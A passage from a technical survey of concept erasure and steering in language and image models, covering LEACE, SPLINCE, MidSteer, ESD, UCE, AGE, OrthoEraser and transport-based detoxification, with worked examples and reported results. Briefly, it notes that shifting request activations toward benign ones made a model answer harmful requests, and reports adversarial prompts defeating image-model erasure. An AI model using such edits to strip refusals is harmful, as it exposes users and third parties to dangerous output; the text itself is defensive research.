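Here μ is the average of all the states, W is a whitening matrix, and P projects onto the direction of the whitened covariance, W·Cov(h, Z). Hidden states spread much further in some directions than others, and their coordinates tend to be correlated. Whitening rotates and rescales the space so that the states spread equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. The formula whitens the state, finds the part along the concept's direction, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it.

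A small example shows why whitening helps. Suppose the states average zero and the concept lies along axis 1. The variance is 2 on axis 1 and 1 on axis 2, and the covariance between the axes is 1. Projection sends (3,1) to (0,1), and LEACE sends it to (1,1). Both edits erase the concept, but the average squared change is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE. The best linear guess for the first coordinate here is the value of the second, and LEACE sets the first coordinate to that guess. In general, for a yes-or-no concept, LEACE replaces the component along the difference in means with its best linear guess from the rest of the state. Plain projection sets that component to zero, and the anchored edit of Marshall and colleagues sets it to the benign average.

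A small edit isn't necessarily safe. LEACE moves both class averages to the overall average, which is (4,1) in the running example, halfway between benign and harmful. Later layers lose the distinction and receive a state typical of neither class. Although LEACE makes the smallest average change, Marshall and colleagues often had worse control over refusal with it than with simple projection.

### What disappears with the concept

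Belrose and colleagues first erased gender from the internal states of BERT, an early language model, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining this classifier on the edited states raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158.

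Erasing a concept that the model depends on does far more damage. A second experiment removed part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer. The edits had to be fitted one layer at a time, because each edit changes the states that the next layer receives. Erasing part of speech with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions instead left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from removing the concept and not from editing as such. An older eraser called SAL, which doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

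LEACE thus avoided much of the unintended damage, but even the smallest possible edit more than doubled the error. Harmful concepts may fall between these two cases. A model can predict a profession without using gender, but it needs some notion of violence to summarise a war or recognise a threat.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect such related information with a method now known as SPLINCE. It adds a second constraint to the LEACE problem. For a label Y that the model should keep, the covariance must stay exactly as it was:

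Cov(h', Z) = 0 and Cov(h', Y) = Cov(h, Y)

Suppose the states are already white, the unwanted concept lies along (1,0), and the useful one lies along (1,2). LEACE deletes the first coordinate and sends (3,4) to (0,4), which also removes part of the useful direction. SPLINCE sends the same state to (2,4), which still lies along (1,2). SPLINCE fails if the two concepts share a single direction, because it can't both delete and keep that direction.

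Holstege and colleagues tested it on the last layer of three Llama models with prompts about people's jobs. They wanted the models to stop assuming that a plumber is a man but still use the factual gender in words such as "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when a job's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means the score has no influence.

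| Model | Stereotype: unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed nearly all the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence. But preserving a covariance evidently doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The covariance with the factual score was the same before and after, yet the factual influence rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3.

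Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice between LEACE and SPLINCE makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice matters when the network's later layers stay fixed, as they do when someone edits a finished language model. SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, because protecting the useful label can require large changes to the states.

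### From erasing to exchanging

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) extend this theory to replacement in *MidSteer*. They first show that ordinary projection, h' = h − (h·s)s, is a special case of LEACE. The two are identical when the hidden states are standardised (they average zero and have equal, uncorrelated spread in every direction), because whitening then has no effect. Real hidden states are not standardised, so projection is generally not the smallest edit that erases the concept.

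Subtracting the component twice gives a reflection, h' = h − 2(h·s)s, which moves the state to the mirror-image position on the other side. For standardised states, this too is the smallest edit of its kind. It reverses the sign of the covariance instead of making it zero:

Cov(h', Z) = −Cov(h, Z)

Gaintseva and colleagues call the general solution LEACE-Switch, which is the LEACE formula with the subtracted part doubled. It has two drawbacks for replacing a concept. It assumes that every text belongs to either the source concept or the target, but if the source is horses and the target is motorcycles, for example, many texts are about neither. It also swaps in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

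Their main method, MidSteer, avoids both problems by using a separate label for each concept, Z₁ for the source and Z₂ for the target. It looks for the smallest affine edit that satisfies

Cov(h', Z₁) = Cov(h, Z₂)

After the edit, texts about the source concept should differ from the average text in the way that texts about the target did before. For standardised states, with c₁ and c₂ for the two original covariances, the solution is

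h' = h + [(c₁·h)/(c₁·c₁)] (c₂ − c₁)

The fraction measures how much of the source concept the state contains, and the edit replaces that amount with the target. If the states are not standardised, the full formula whitens them first and undoes the whitening afterwards. If the target label is 0 for every text, c₂ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE. If the target is the absence of the source, c₂ equals −c₁ and the formula becomes LEACE-Switch.

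In a worked example with standardised states, the source concept lies on axis 1 and an equally strong target concept lies on axis 2. Erasure and reflection act on the direction of their difference, s = (1,−1)/√2.

| State | Erase the difference | Reflect | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: (3, 0.5) | (1.75, 1.75) | (0.5, 3) | (0, 3.5) |
| Target: (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Other, slightly like the source: (0.6, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |

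Erasure leaves the source state with equal amounts of both concepts. Reflection swaps the source state's coordinates, but it also swaps those of the target state, which needed no correction. MidSteer converts all 3 units of the source into the target and leaves the target state unchanged, because that state has no source component. In the last row, every method changes a bystander that partly resembles the source.

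MidSteer also eases a problem with translation, which shifts benign states as far as harmful ones unless a classifier picks out the harmful ones. The size of MidSteer's shift depends on the state, so one matrix can handle every input. Gaintseva and colleagues apply this matrix to the outputs of the attention layers and can fold it into the weights there, which adds no running time. MidSteer moves every source state in the same direction, so the target is generic, but it leaves the rest of the state intact. Methods that match the averages and spreads of whole classes solve a different problem.

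### Turning horses into motorcycles

The clearest test used SDXL, a model that generates images from text. Gaintseva and colleagues used 80 prompt templates, such as "a photo of a dirty …", and generated ten images of each subject per template. They scored the images with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a phrase. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the images before and after the edit using features from a vision network. A higher FID means a larger change. The edit should leave motorcycles alone, so a high FID is bad for motorcycle prompts but not for horse prompts. Each method ran at the strength its theory prescribes.

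| Edit | Horse prompts: match to "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts: match to "motorcycle" | FID, motorcycle prompts | FID, cow prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Plain reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. Plain reflection and LEACE-Switch also turned motorcycles into horses, as the theory predicts, while MidSteer left motorcycles almost unchanged. MidSteer did barely better than LEACE-Switch on cows, pigs, dogs and legislators, so its advantage over LEACE-Switch in this test comes almost entirely from preserving motorcycles. Its improvement over plain reflection on cows comes mainly from whitening.

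In the language model Llama-2-7B, the same exchange required a larger shift than the theory prescribes. The researchers multiplied the shift by a strength β, where β = 1 is the exact solution. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, scored the model's texts about horses from 0 to 10 for each concept. Without an edit, the texts scored 9.8 for horses and 0.1 for motorcycles. At β = 1 the scores were 9.7 and 0.1, so the exact solution had almost no effect. At β = 2 they were 1.2 and 8.6, and at β = 3 they were 0.1 and 9.5. The edit may need this extra strength because it acts only on attention outputs, while information about the word "horse" can also reach later layers through the rest of the residual stream.

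Raising the strength changes bystander concepts more, as the worked example shows. At β = 1, MidSteer moves the bystander from (0.6, 0) to (0, 0.6). At β = 5, it moves the same state to (−2.4, 3), about as far along the target axis as a converted source state was at β = 1. When Gaintseva and colleagues turned dogs into cats at β = 5, texts about wolves fell from 9.5 to 6.3 on the wolf score and rose from 0 to 3.9 on the cat score. Turning chihuahuas into muffins at β = 5 cut the score of texts about dogs from 9.7 to 3.7. In the dog-to-cat test at β = 5, ordinary steering left wolves nearly intact but converted far fewer dogs. The best compromise for that test was around β = 3, where MidSteer replaced nearly all the dogs while texts about wolves still scored 9.2.

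### Toxicity and violence

For a safety test, Gaintseva and colleagues replaced toxicity with helpfulness in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They had the model continue the openings of toxic texts and measured the toxicity of the continuations with a classifier. They used a reward model to score helpfulness and a language model to judge whether texts on sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics stayed on topic. In the table, "ordinary steering" subtracts the projection multiplied by a strength, where a strength of 1 deletes the component and 2 reflects it.

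| Edit | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated topics, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary steering, strength 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.1 |
| LEACE-Switch, strength 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.5 |
| MidSteer, strength 1 | 0.388 | 0.118 | 8.5 |
| MidSteer, strength 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.5 |

At strength 5, MidSteer cut toxicity by about a quarter and kept the score on unrelated topics at 8.48, while ordinary steering lowered that score to 3.11 without reducing toxicity. This is good evidence that the choice of edit affects the model's competence. The evidence that MidSteer replaces toxicity with helpfulness is weaker, since the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117 or 0.118 at every strength. At strength 1, where the covariances match as the theory requires, toxicity was slightly higher than without the edit.

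The advantage did not carry over to a second model, Qwen2.5-14B. Toxicity there started at 0.265, and the lowest value was 0.245 for MidSteer, 0.244 for LEACE-Switch and 0.239 for ordinary steering, which again damaged helpfulness. The scores also moved up and down irregularly as the strength increased. In Llama, MidSteer's score went from 0.309 to 0.330 to 0.281 at strengths 3, 4 and 5, so differences of two or three hundredths may well be noise.

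The competence measures have gaps too. The researchers gave the edited models MMLU questions but only compared the wording of their answers with the unedited model's, which doesn't show whether the answers were correct. They estimated the covariances at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write. They did not measure refusal, which is a serious omission because moving request states toward benign ones made models answer harmful requests in Rumbelow's experiment. Exchanging toxicity for helpfulness might do the same.

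The image version of the safety test exchanged violence for peace in SDXL. On the paper's summary measure, the violence score fell from 99.6 to 6.0 with MidSteer at strength 5, compared with 20.8 for ordinary steering and 28.2 for LEACE-Switch. Gaintseva and colleagues write that MidSteer also had the highest peace score, but the summary scores they report are 94.0 for MidSteer and 96.5 for ordinary steering. MidSteer changed the images most, with an FID of 134.6 against 122.2 and 121.6 for the other two.

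A finer breakdown by raw CLIP scores shows different results. On prompts about violence, all three methods produced images that matched "violence" about equally well, with scores between 51.9 and 52.8, while MidSteer's images matched "peace" best. On prompts about peace, MidSteer changed the images least. But it changed images of anger more than the other methods did, and at strength 5 these matched "peace" better than "anger". This is the same drift as with wolves and cats, since images of anger presumably share something with images of violence. It may be a side effect or a welcome extension, depending on what the developer wanted to remove.

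All of these language models are small and several years behind current ones. The method also needs the source concept to leave a linear trace in the layer it edits. A weak trace is risky because the formula divides by its size, and with no trace it would divide by zero. If the source's trace in the worked example were a tenth as strong as the target's, MidSteer would send (3, 0.5) to (0, 30.5), far outside the normal range.

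### What zero covariance leaves behind

Linear guardedness concerns averages, and two groups of states can have the same average but differ in many other ways. If toxic states lay at either −3 or 3 on some axis and harmless ones near 0, no linear classifier on that axis could separate them, but a rule based on distance from zero easily could. The later layers of a transformer are not linear, so the model may still be able to use a concept that linear classifiers can't detect.

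He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information remains in practice. They used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' hidden states for face photographs. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.538 to 0.554, because averages estimated from one sample don't quite match those of another. A small neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903, which shows that nearly all the information was still available to a nonlinear classifier.

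He and colleagues also prove that some of it has to remain if the concept is correlated with something worth keeping. Suppose that most professors in a set of biographies are men, and that the edited states still separate professors from other people. The average for men then contains more of the "professor" signal than the average for women. The two averages can be equal only if men and women within the same profession differ in a way that offsets this, and that difference reveals their gender. SPLINCE can't avoid this, because it keeps the "professor" signal by design.

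He and colleagues tested LEACE on chest X-rays, where the useful label was a collapsed lung and the concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube. LEACE cut a linear classifier's score for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. It also failed to hide the tube, since an attacker's score for detecting it among patients with the same diagnosis fell only from 0.870 to 0.771. Erasing only the tube-related differences within each diagnosis brought the lung score back up to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as after the first edit. Much of the damage to the lung score had therefore come from choosing the wrong target for erasure.

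Nonlinear erasers can remove more of a concept than linear ones, but they also remove some useful information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erase a concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost in the process. They lost less when they started from the internal states of more capable models, which separate concepts better.

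Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine nonlinear erasure with replacement. They train one network to compress a hidden state into a code that is statistically independent of the concept, and a second network to rebuild the state from the code and the concept's label. The code alone is the erased state. Given a different label, the second network produces the state that the same input might have had with the other concept. This method comes closer to a matched target than MidSteer does, because the code keeps everything else about the input. It also needs no benign version of each text.

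Simai and colleagues prove that the erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept. Training meets both conditions only approximately. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the state, which is unlikely to hold for harmful content. Toxic texts differ from harmless ones in topic, tone and vocabulary, so treating toxicity as a separate label requires deciding which of those differences are part of it.

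## Image generators: erasing a concept or replacing it with a substitute

A developer who erases a concept from an image generator has to decide what the model should draw instead. MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles only as a test, but in practice the choice of replacement affects both how thoroughly the concept disappears and how much else the model loses. Experiments can measure both effects directly by using a classifier to count how often each object still appears in the pictures.

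### How a prompt controls the image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains. At each step, an image network predicts the noise in the current image x. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors c, which the image network takes in through cross-attention layers. These layers multiply each vector by two matrices to get a key, W_k c, and a value, W_v c. Each part of the image takes in the values whose keys match it best, so the word "horse" mostly affects the region where a horse is forming. In the formulas below, ε(x, c) is the original model's prediction for prompt c and ε(x) is its prediction for an empty prompt. The difference between them is the prompt's contribution, which generators usually multiply by a factor above 1 to make the image follow the prompt more closely.

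### Two training targets from 2023

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used this difference in reverse, a technique known as negative guidance. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), retrains the model until its prediction for the unwanted concept c is close to

ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where η sets the strength. At η = 0, the target would be the prediction for an empty prompt, which is a generic safe target. At η = 1, it is the mirror image of the concept's prediction on the far side of the empty prompt's. If some coordinate of the prediction is 2 for an empty prompt and 6 for the concept, the target is −2 at η = 1 and −10 at η = 3. No real prompt has to produce such a prediction, so ESD belongs with the removal methods.

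On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD reduced this to 134. Raising the erasure strength η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity erased from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. ESD was also used to erase ten object classes, one at a time. On average, a classifier's recognition rate fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and to 63.2% for the other nine. When the erased class was churches, ESD sometimes removed only the crosses.

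Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, specified a substitute instead. They wrote pairs of prompts such as "a cute little Grumpy Cat" and "a cute little cat", and trained the model to make the same prediction for both:

loss = |ε_new(x, Grumpy Cat prompt) − ε_new(x, cat prompt)|

Each training step treats the second prediction as fixed. This prediction is a matched target because the rest of the prompt stays the same. A retain loss on ordinary cat images keeps the edit from affecting "cat" itself.

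Kumari and colleagues also tried making the model worse at predicting Grumpy Cat images without giving it a substitute to predict. The images gradually turned to noise, and related concepts degraded more. This baseline is cruder than ESD, which at least trains the model towards a definite prediction. Matched targets also worked on eight images the model had memorised from its training data. The benign versions were paraphrases of the original prompts that rarely triggered the copy, and near-copies fell from 60.1% of outputs to 0.3%.

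Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, needs no training. It changes only the cross-attention matrices, choosing the W that minimises

Σ |W c_i − W_old c_i*|² over erased concepts + Σ |W c_j − W_old c_j|² over kept concepts

The first sum gives each erased concept c_i the key or value of its substitute c_i*. The second is a retain loss. An exact formula gives the minimum, so the edit takes less than a minute. The substitute was a broad concept such as "art" for an artist's style and the empty prompt for nudity.

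On the same ten object classes, UCE cut recognition of the erased class to 2.6% and left the others at 79.8%, much better than ESD on both counts. But ESD had retrained the parts of the network outside cross-attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target. In the UCE paper's nudity test, ESD reduced nudity by 64% and UCE by only 49%. Many of the test's prompts never mention nudity, so it is hard to prevent by changing how the network responds to particular words.

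### Which substitute works best

Kumari and colleagues found that "British Shorthair Cat" and "Felidae" both worked as substitutes for Grumpy Cat, and concluded that their method was robust to the choice of substitute. Two years later, in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that the choice strongly affects the concepts a developer wants to keep.

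They built a test set of 25 objects in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. For each object, they generated 500 images and counted how often an image classifier included the right label among its five best guesses. The damage that erasing one concept does to another is the drop in this score:

damage to j from erasing e = score of j before − score of j after

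Objects counted as close if a classifier often confused their labels. For example, its ten best guesses included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 of 500 images of English springers, and "Border collie" for 39.

When the target was the empty prompt, erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. Erasing English springers, for example, made images of other dogs much worse but had little effect on most vehicles and instruments. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the original model already had trouble drawing. Their images got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. Erasing concept A could also damage concept B more than erasing B damaged A.

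Bui and colleagues then erased one concept from each group with seven different targets, which fall into five kinds.

| Target | Erasure | Damage to other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Weakest | Least |
| Close relative, such as Clumber spaniel for English springer | Effective | Low |
| Parent category, such as dog | Slightly weaker | Relatives still suffer |
| Unrelated concept | Effective | About the same as for an empty prompt |
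| Empty prompt | Effective | High for relatives |

Their rule is to choose a target that is closely related to the erased concept but not a synonym. The algebra of closed-form editing suggests why this works. Suppose a developer edits one concept c and applies a general penalty λ|W − W_old|² instead of listing concepts to keep. The output for any other concept d then changes by

(W_old c* − W_old c) × (c·d) / (λ + |c|²)

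The factor c·d is large when d resembles c, so the damage is concentrated near c. The first factor is the distance from the old output to the substitute's output, so a closer substitute does proportionally less damage. With a perfect synonym, this factor is zero, so nothing changes and the concept is not erased. The experiments used a nonlinear network, for which this formula is only an analogy.

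Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). For each erased concept e, it searches a list of words for the target t that makes this loss largest, while training makes the loss smaller:

|ε_new(x, e) − ε(x, t)|² + λ|ε_new(x, t) − ε(x, t)|²

The first term is large when the target looks different from the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The second term is large when the edit disturbs the target, which favours concepts closely related to the erased one. Training then steers the erased concept toward this vulnerable target while also protecting the target from the edit.

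The table compares AGE with the older methods on two tests. "Erased" is the share of images in which the classifier no longer found the unwanted object, and "kept" is the share in which it still found an object that should have remained.

| Method | 5 objects: erased | 5 objects: kept | 25 objects: erased | 25 objects: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.4 | 97.6 | 3.3 | 96.8 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 72.1 |
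| UCE | 100 | 49.5 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 96.8 | 66.5 | – | – |
| AGE, targets from ImageNet labels | 95.7 | 95.6 | 65.6 | 91.8 |
| AGE, targets from common English words | – | – | 80.2 | 73.9 |

When erasing five objects, AGE preserved nearly everything else with little loss of erasure. With 25, the result depended on the word list that supplied the substitutes. With ImageNet labels, which name specific objects, AGE preserved far more than ESD but erased less. With common English words, it performed almost the same as ESD, so substitutes from an unsuitable list gave little advantage. UCE's fixed target left the model unable to draw any of the objects.

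A target can also be too close to the erased concept. When Bui and colleagues asked ChatGPT for lists of lookalikes to use as candidates, the search replaced "church" with "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". Across the five erased objects, only 41.8% of images then counted as erased, compared with 93.5% when the candidates were ImageNet labels.

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule more tightly by changing only the substitute, not the erasure algorithm. Across ten concepts, substitutes that overlapped with the target erased least, while unrelated ones erased more but did the most damage. Siblings, which share the target's parent category but have incompatible defining features, gave the best average balance between erasure and damage. *SELECT* uses its own score for this balance, which gives no credit for erasure beyond a set threshold.

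Zhang and colleagues also found that celebrities were less sensitive to the choice than artistic styles or objects, and that "corgi" was less sensitive than "dog". This may explain the early result with Grumpy Cat, since a single recognisable animal is a very specific concept.

Methods differ in whether they use a sibling concept as the substitute. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses the parent category, or a sibling if there is no clear parent. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite the whole prompt, so that "a topless woman in garden" becomes "a woman in summer dress in garden". They then retrain the text encoder until a second network can't distinguish the hidden states of the unsafe prompts from those of the rewritten ones. The second network compares the two sets as a whole, so the training doesn't force each unsafe prompt to match its own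 rewrite.

Farashah and colleagues prove a bound on what this achieves:

risk on unsafe prompts ≤ risk on benign prompts + ½d

Risk is the probability that the concept appears in the image, and d is twice the largest gap between the rates at which any classifier in a chosen family flags members of the two sets. The family has to include classifiers that can recognise which states lead to the concept, but LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Training against one network makes d small only to the extent that no other classifier in the family is better at telling the two sets apart.

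### Removal that spares benign features

The strongest recent case for removal is a run-time edit from Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*. It has no substitute and instead limits the directions in which the edit can move a state. The method starts from the features, or units, of a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, and works in three steps:

1. It picks out the sensitive units, which are much more active on unsafe prompts than on safe ones.
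2. It subtracts their contribution and checks which other units change most. These are the coupled units, benign features that overlap with the harmful ones.
3. It removes from the harmful direction d everything that lies in the space P spanned by the coupled units, and subtracts the rest: h' = h − λ(I − P)d.

Suppose the state is (7,3), the harmful contribution to it is (4,2), and axis 2 carries a benign feature. Plain subtraction gives (3,1), which damages that feature. The restricted edit subtracts only (4,0) and gives (3,3). The second coordinate stays at 3 however large λ is, but the first can still overshoot. Like SPLINCE, the method fails if the harmful direction lies entirely within the protected space.

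Shi and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images from unsafe prompts and measured quality on ordinary prompts with CLIP scores and FID.

| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Detections | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Suppress the sensitive units | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Suppress the coupled units | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

Suppressing only the coupled units damaged the images and left nearly all the unsafe content in place. It left 604 detections, slightly more than the 598 left by suppressing randomly chosen units. The coupled units therefore seem to carry ordinary visual content, and disturbing them lowers image quality with almost no gain in safety.

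The gap in FID is probably smaller than it looks. Shi and colleagues describe FID as a comparison with the original model's images, and list ESD at 16.88. But the UCE paper measured versions of ESD at 2.33 and 3.73 against the original model's images, and at 14.45 and 14.16 against real photographs, so the figures for the older methods may come from a comparison with photographs. The row for suppressing the sensitive units is also identical to the results listed for an earlier method, SNCE, so it may not be a test of OrthoEraser with only the projection switched off. The CLIP scores don't depend on a set of comparison images, and they are also better for the restricted edit.

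More than half of the original 646 detections were feet, bellies and armpits, so the count overstates the explicit content. The share of images showing violence fell from 40.1% to 15.6%, slightly worse than the 14.2% for an older method, RECE. The attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 34.6% on one set of adversarial prompts and from 83.1% to 2.7% on another.

These results show that removal can cause little collateral damage if it avoids the right features. They don't show that removal beats a well-chosen substitute, because Shi and colleagues did not include AGE in their comparison. Among the 2023 methods they compared, Kumari and colleagues' substitute left 95 detections, ESD left 121 and UCE left 186, so neither approach was consistently better.

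### From images to text

An image generator's image network receives only the text encoder's vectors, not the words of the prompt. If an edit gives "garbage truck" the keys and values of "moving van", the network may have no other trace of the garbage truck. A chat model still has the original request to answer, as in Rumbelow's experiment, so substitution on the prompt side is much safer for images than for chat. Even for images, it can miss other prompts that produce the same content. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the model could still produce his *Starry Night* when a prompt named the painting.

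UCE's formula is also hard to transfer to language models. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it works in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, but most chat models have no separate cross-attention layers for the prompt and process it in the same attention layers as the answer. Negative guidance transfers more easily. *Obliviate* (2026) applies it to image generators that, like language models, produce one token at a time. Stronger guidance again erased more but reduced image quality, and quality fell much faster in some models than in others.

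Text also has to remain fluent after a concept is erased. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that an erasure loss alone was not enough for this in smaller models, so those models were trained further to acknowledge the erased concept and suggest another topic. This in effect gives the model a substitute for the erased content.

When the aim is safety, a substitute has to be safe as well as close in topic. A moving van is a harmless replacement for a garbage truck, but the closest relative of instructions for one poison may be instructions for another. A fluent answer about the wrong substance could mislead the user. If erasing a concept from a language model also mainly damages related concepts, then erasing knowledge of dangerous viruses would mostly hurt neighbouring parts of biology, and an average MMLU score might not show that loss.

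## Moving toxic activations onto non-toxic ones

Developers editing an image generator can name a substitute for each unwanted object, such as a moving van for a garbage truck. Toxicity has no such substitute, because non-toxic text can be about anything, so researchers have used a population of non-toxic hidden states as the target. They collect many toxic and non-toxic texts and look for a map that gives the hidden states of toxic texts the same statistics as those of non-toxic texts. The methods differ mainly in which statistics they match.

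### From averages to spreads

The simplest choice is translation, h' = h + (μ_safe − μ_harm), which matches only the averages. Singh and colleagues, who proved that it is the smallest affine edit to do so, also solved a harder version of the problem, in which the toxic states must end up with the same covariance matrix as the non-toxic ones. This matrix, Σ, records how widely the states spread along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together (LEACE uses a different covariance, between the states and a concept label). The smallest affine edit is now

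h' = μ_safe + A(h − μ_harm)

A = Σ_harm^(−½) (Σ_harm^(½) Σ_safe Σ_harm^(½))^(½) Σ_harm^(−½)

where the power ½ means a matrix square root. The edit takes the state's offset from the toxic average, stretches or squeezes it with A, and adds the result to the non-toxic average. If the two classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the bracket becomes Σ², its square root is Σ, and A is the identity matrix. The edit then reduces to translation.

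In the running example, the benign states average (2,1) and the harmful ones (6,1). Suppose the harmful states spread twice as widely as the benign ones along axis 1 and equally widely along axis 2, with no correlation between the axes. A then halves the first coordinate of the offset. The state at (7,3) has an offset of (1,2) from the harmful average, which becomes (0.5,2), so the state moves to (2.5,3). Translation would move it to (3,3).

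The same formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving its points as little as possible. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the map with the smallest average squared movement is exactly this affine one. In one dimension, where A is just σ_safe/σ_harm, the cost is

(μ_safe − μ_harm)² + (σ_safe − σ_harm)²

with σ for the standard deviation. Translation is therefore the best transport only when the two distributions have the same spread. Real hidden states aren't exactly Gaussian, so the affine map matches their averages and covariances but may miss finer structure.

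Matching both the averages and covariances of two classes' hidden states hides more about the class than matching averages alone. Singh and colleagues moved the hidden states of men's biographies onto those of women's, then compared how a profession classifier performed on the two groups. In BERT, the typical gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions was 0.155 before the edit, 0.141 after matching averages and 0.093 after matching both. LEACE, which also matches only averages, gave 0.137. Matching both lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.9% to 78.5%.

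To reduce toxicity, they edited the last hidden state of GPT-2 large, an older language model, at each step of generation. They edited a state only when it was closer to the average toxic state than to the average non-toxic one. They sampled 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater.

| Method | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Share rated toxic | Perplexity of the text |
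|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Match averages | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Match averages and covariances | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| DExperts, which needs extra training | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |

The full map removed more toxicity than translation but also made the text less fluent. The experiment did not compare the two at equal fluency, so part of the full map's advantage may come from a stronger intervention. Neither map did as well as DExperts. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they fitted the maps on the last token of complete comments but applied them at every step of generation.

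The full map is also hard to estimate. A hidden state in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 2,304 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries. A few thousand comments are too few to estimate that many numbers reliably. Some run-time defences avoid the problem by transporting only selected features. Another solution is to ignore the correlations and treat each coordinate separately.

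### Linear-AcT: one neuron at a time

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, took this second route. Their method, Linear-AcT, fits a separate one-dimensional map for each neuron, meaning each number in a layer's output. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on toxic and non-toxic sentences. For each neuron, average its values over the tokens of a sentence, which leaves one number per sentence.
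2. Sort the toxic numbers and the non-toxic numbers from lowest to highest, and pair them by rank. In one dimension, this pairing is the optimal transport.
3. Fit a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β, that predicts the non-toxic number in each pair from the toxic one.
4. Apply the maps for the first layer, run the model again, and fit the second layer on the states that result. Continue through the network in this way, so that each map accounts for the earlier edits.
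5. Choose a strength λ between 0 and 1, and replace each value a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

Least squares gives the slope and intercept of the line:

ω = Σ (a − m_a)(b − m_b) / Σ (a − m_a)², β = m_b − ω m_a

Here a and b are the paired toxic and non-toxic values, and m_a and m_b are their averages. (The paper prints the squared deviations of b below the line, which doesn't solve the least-squares problem it states.)

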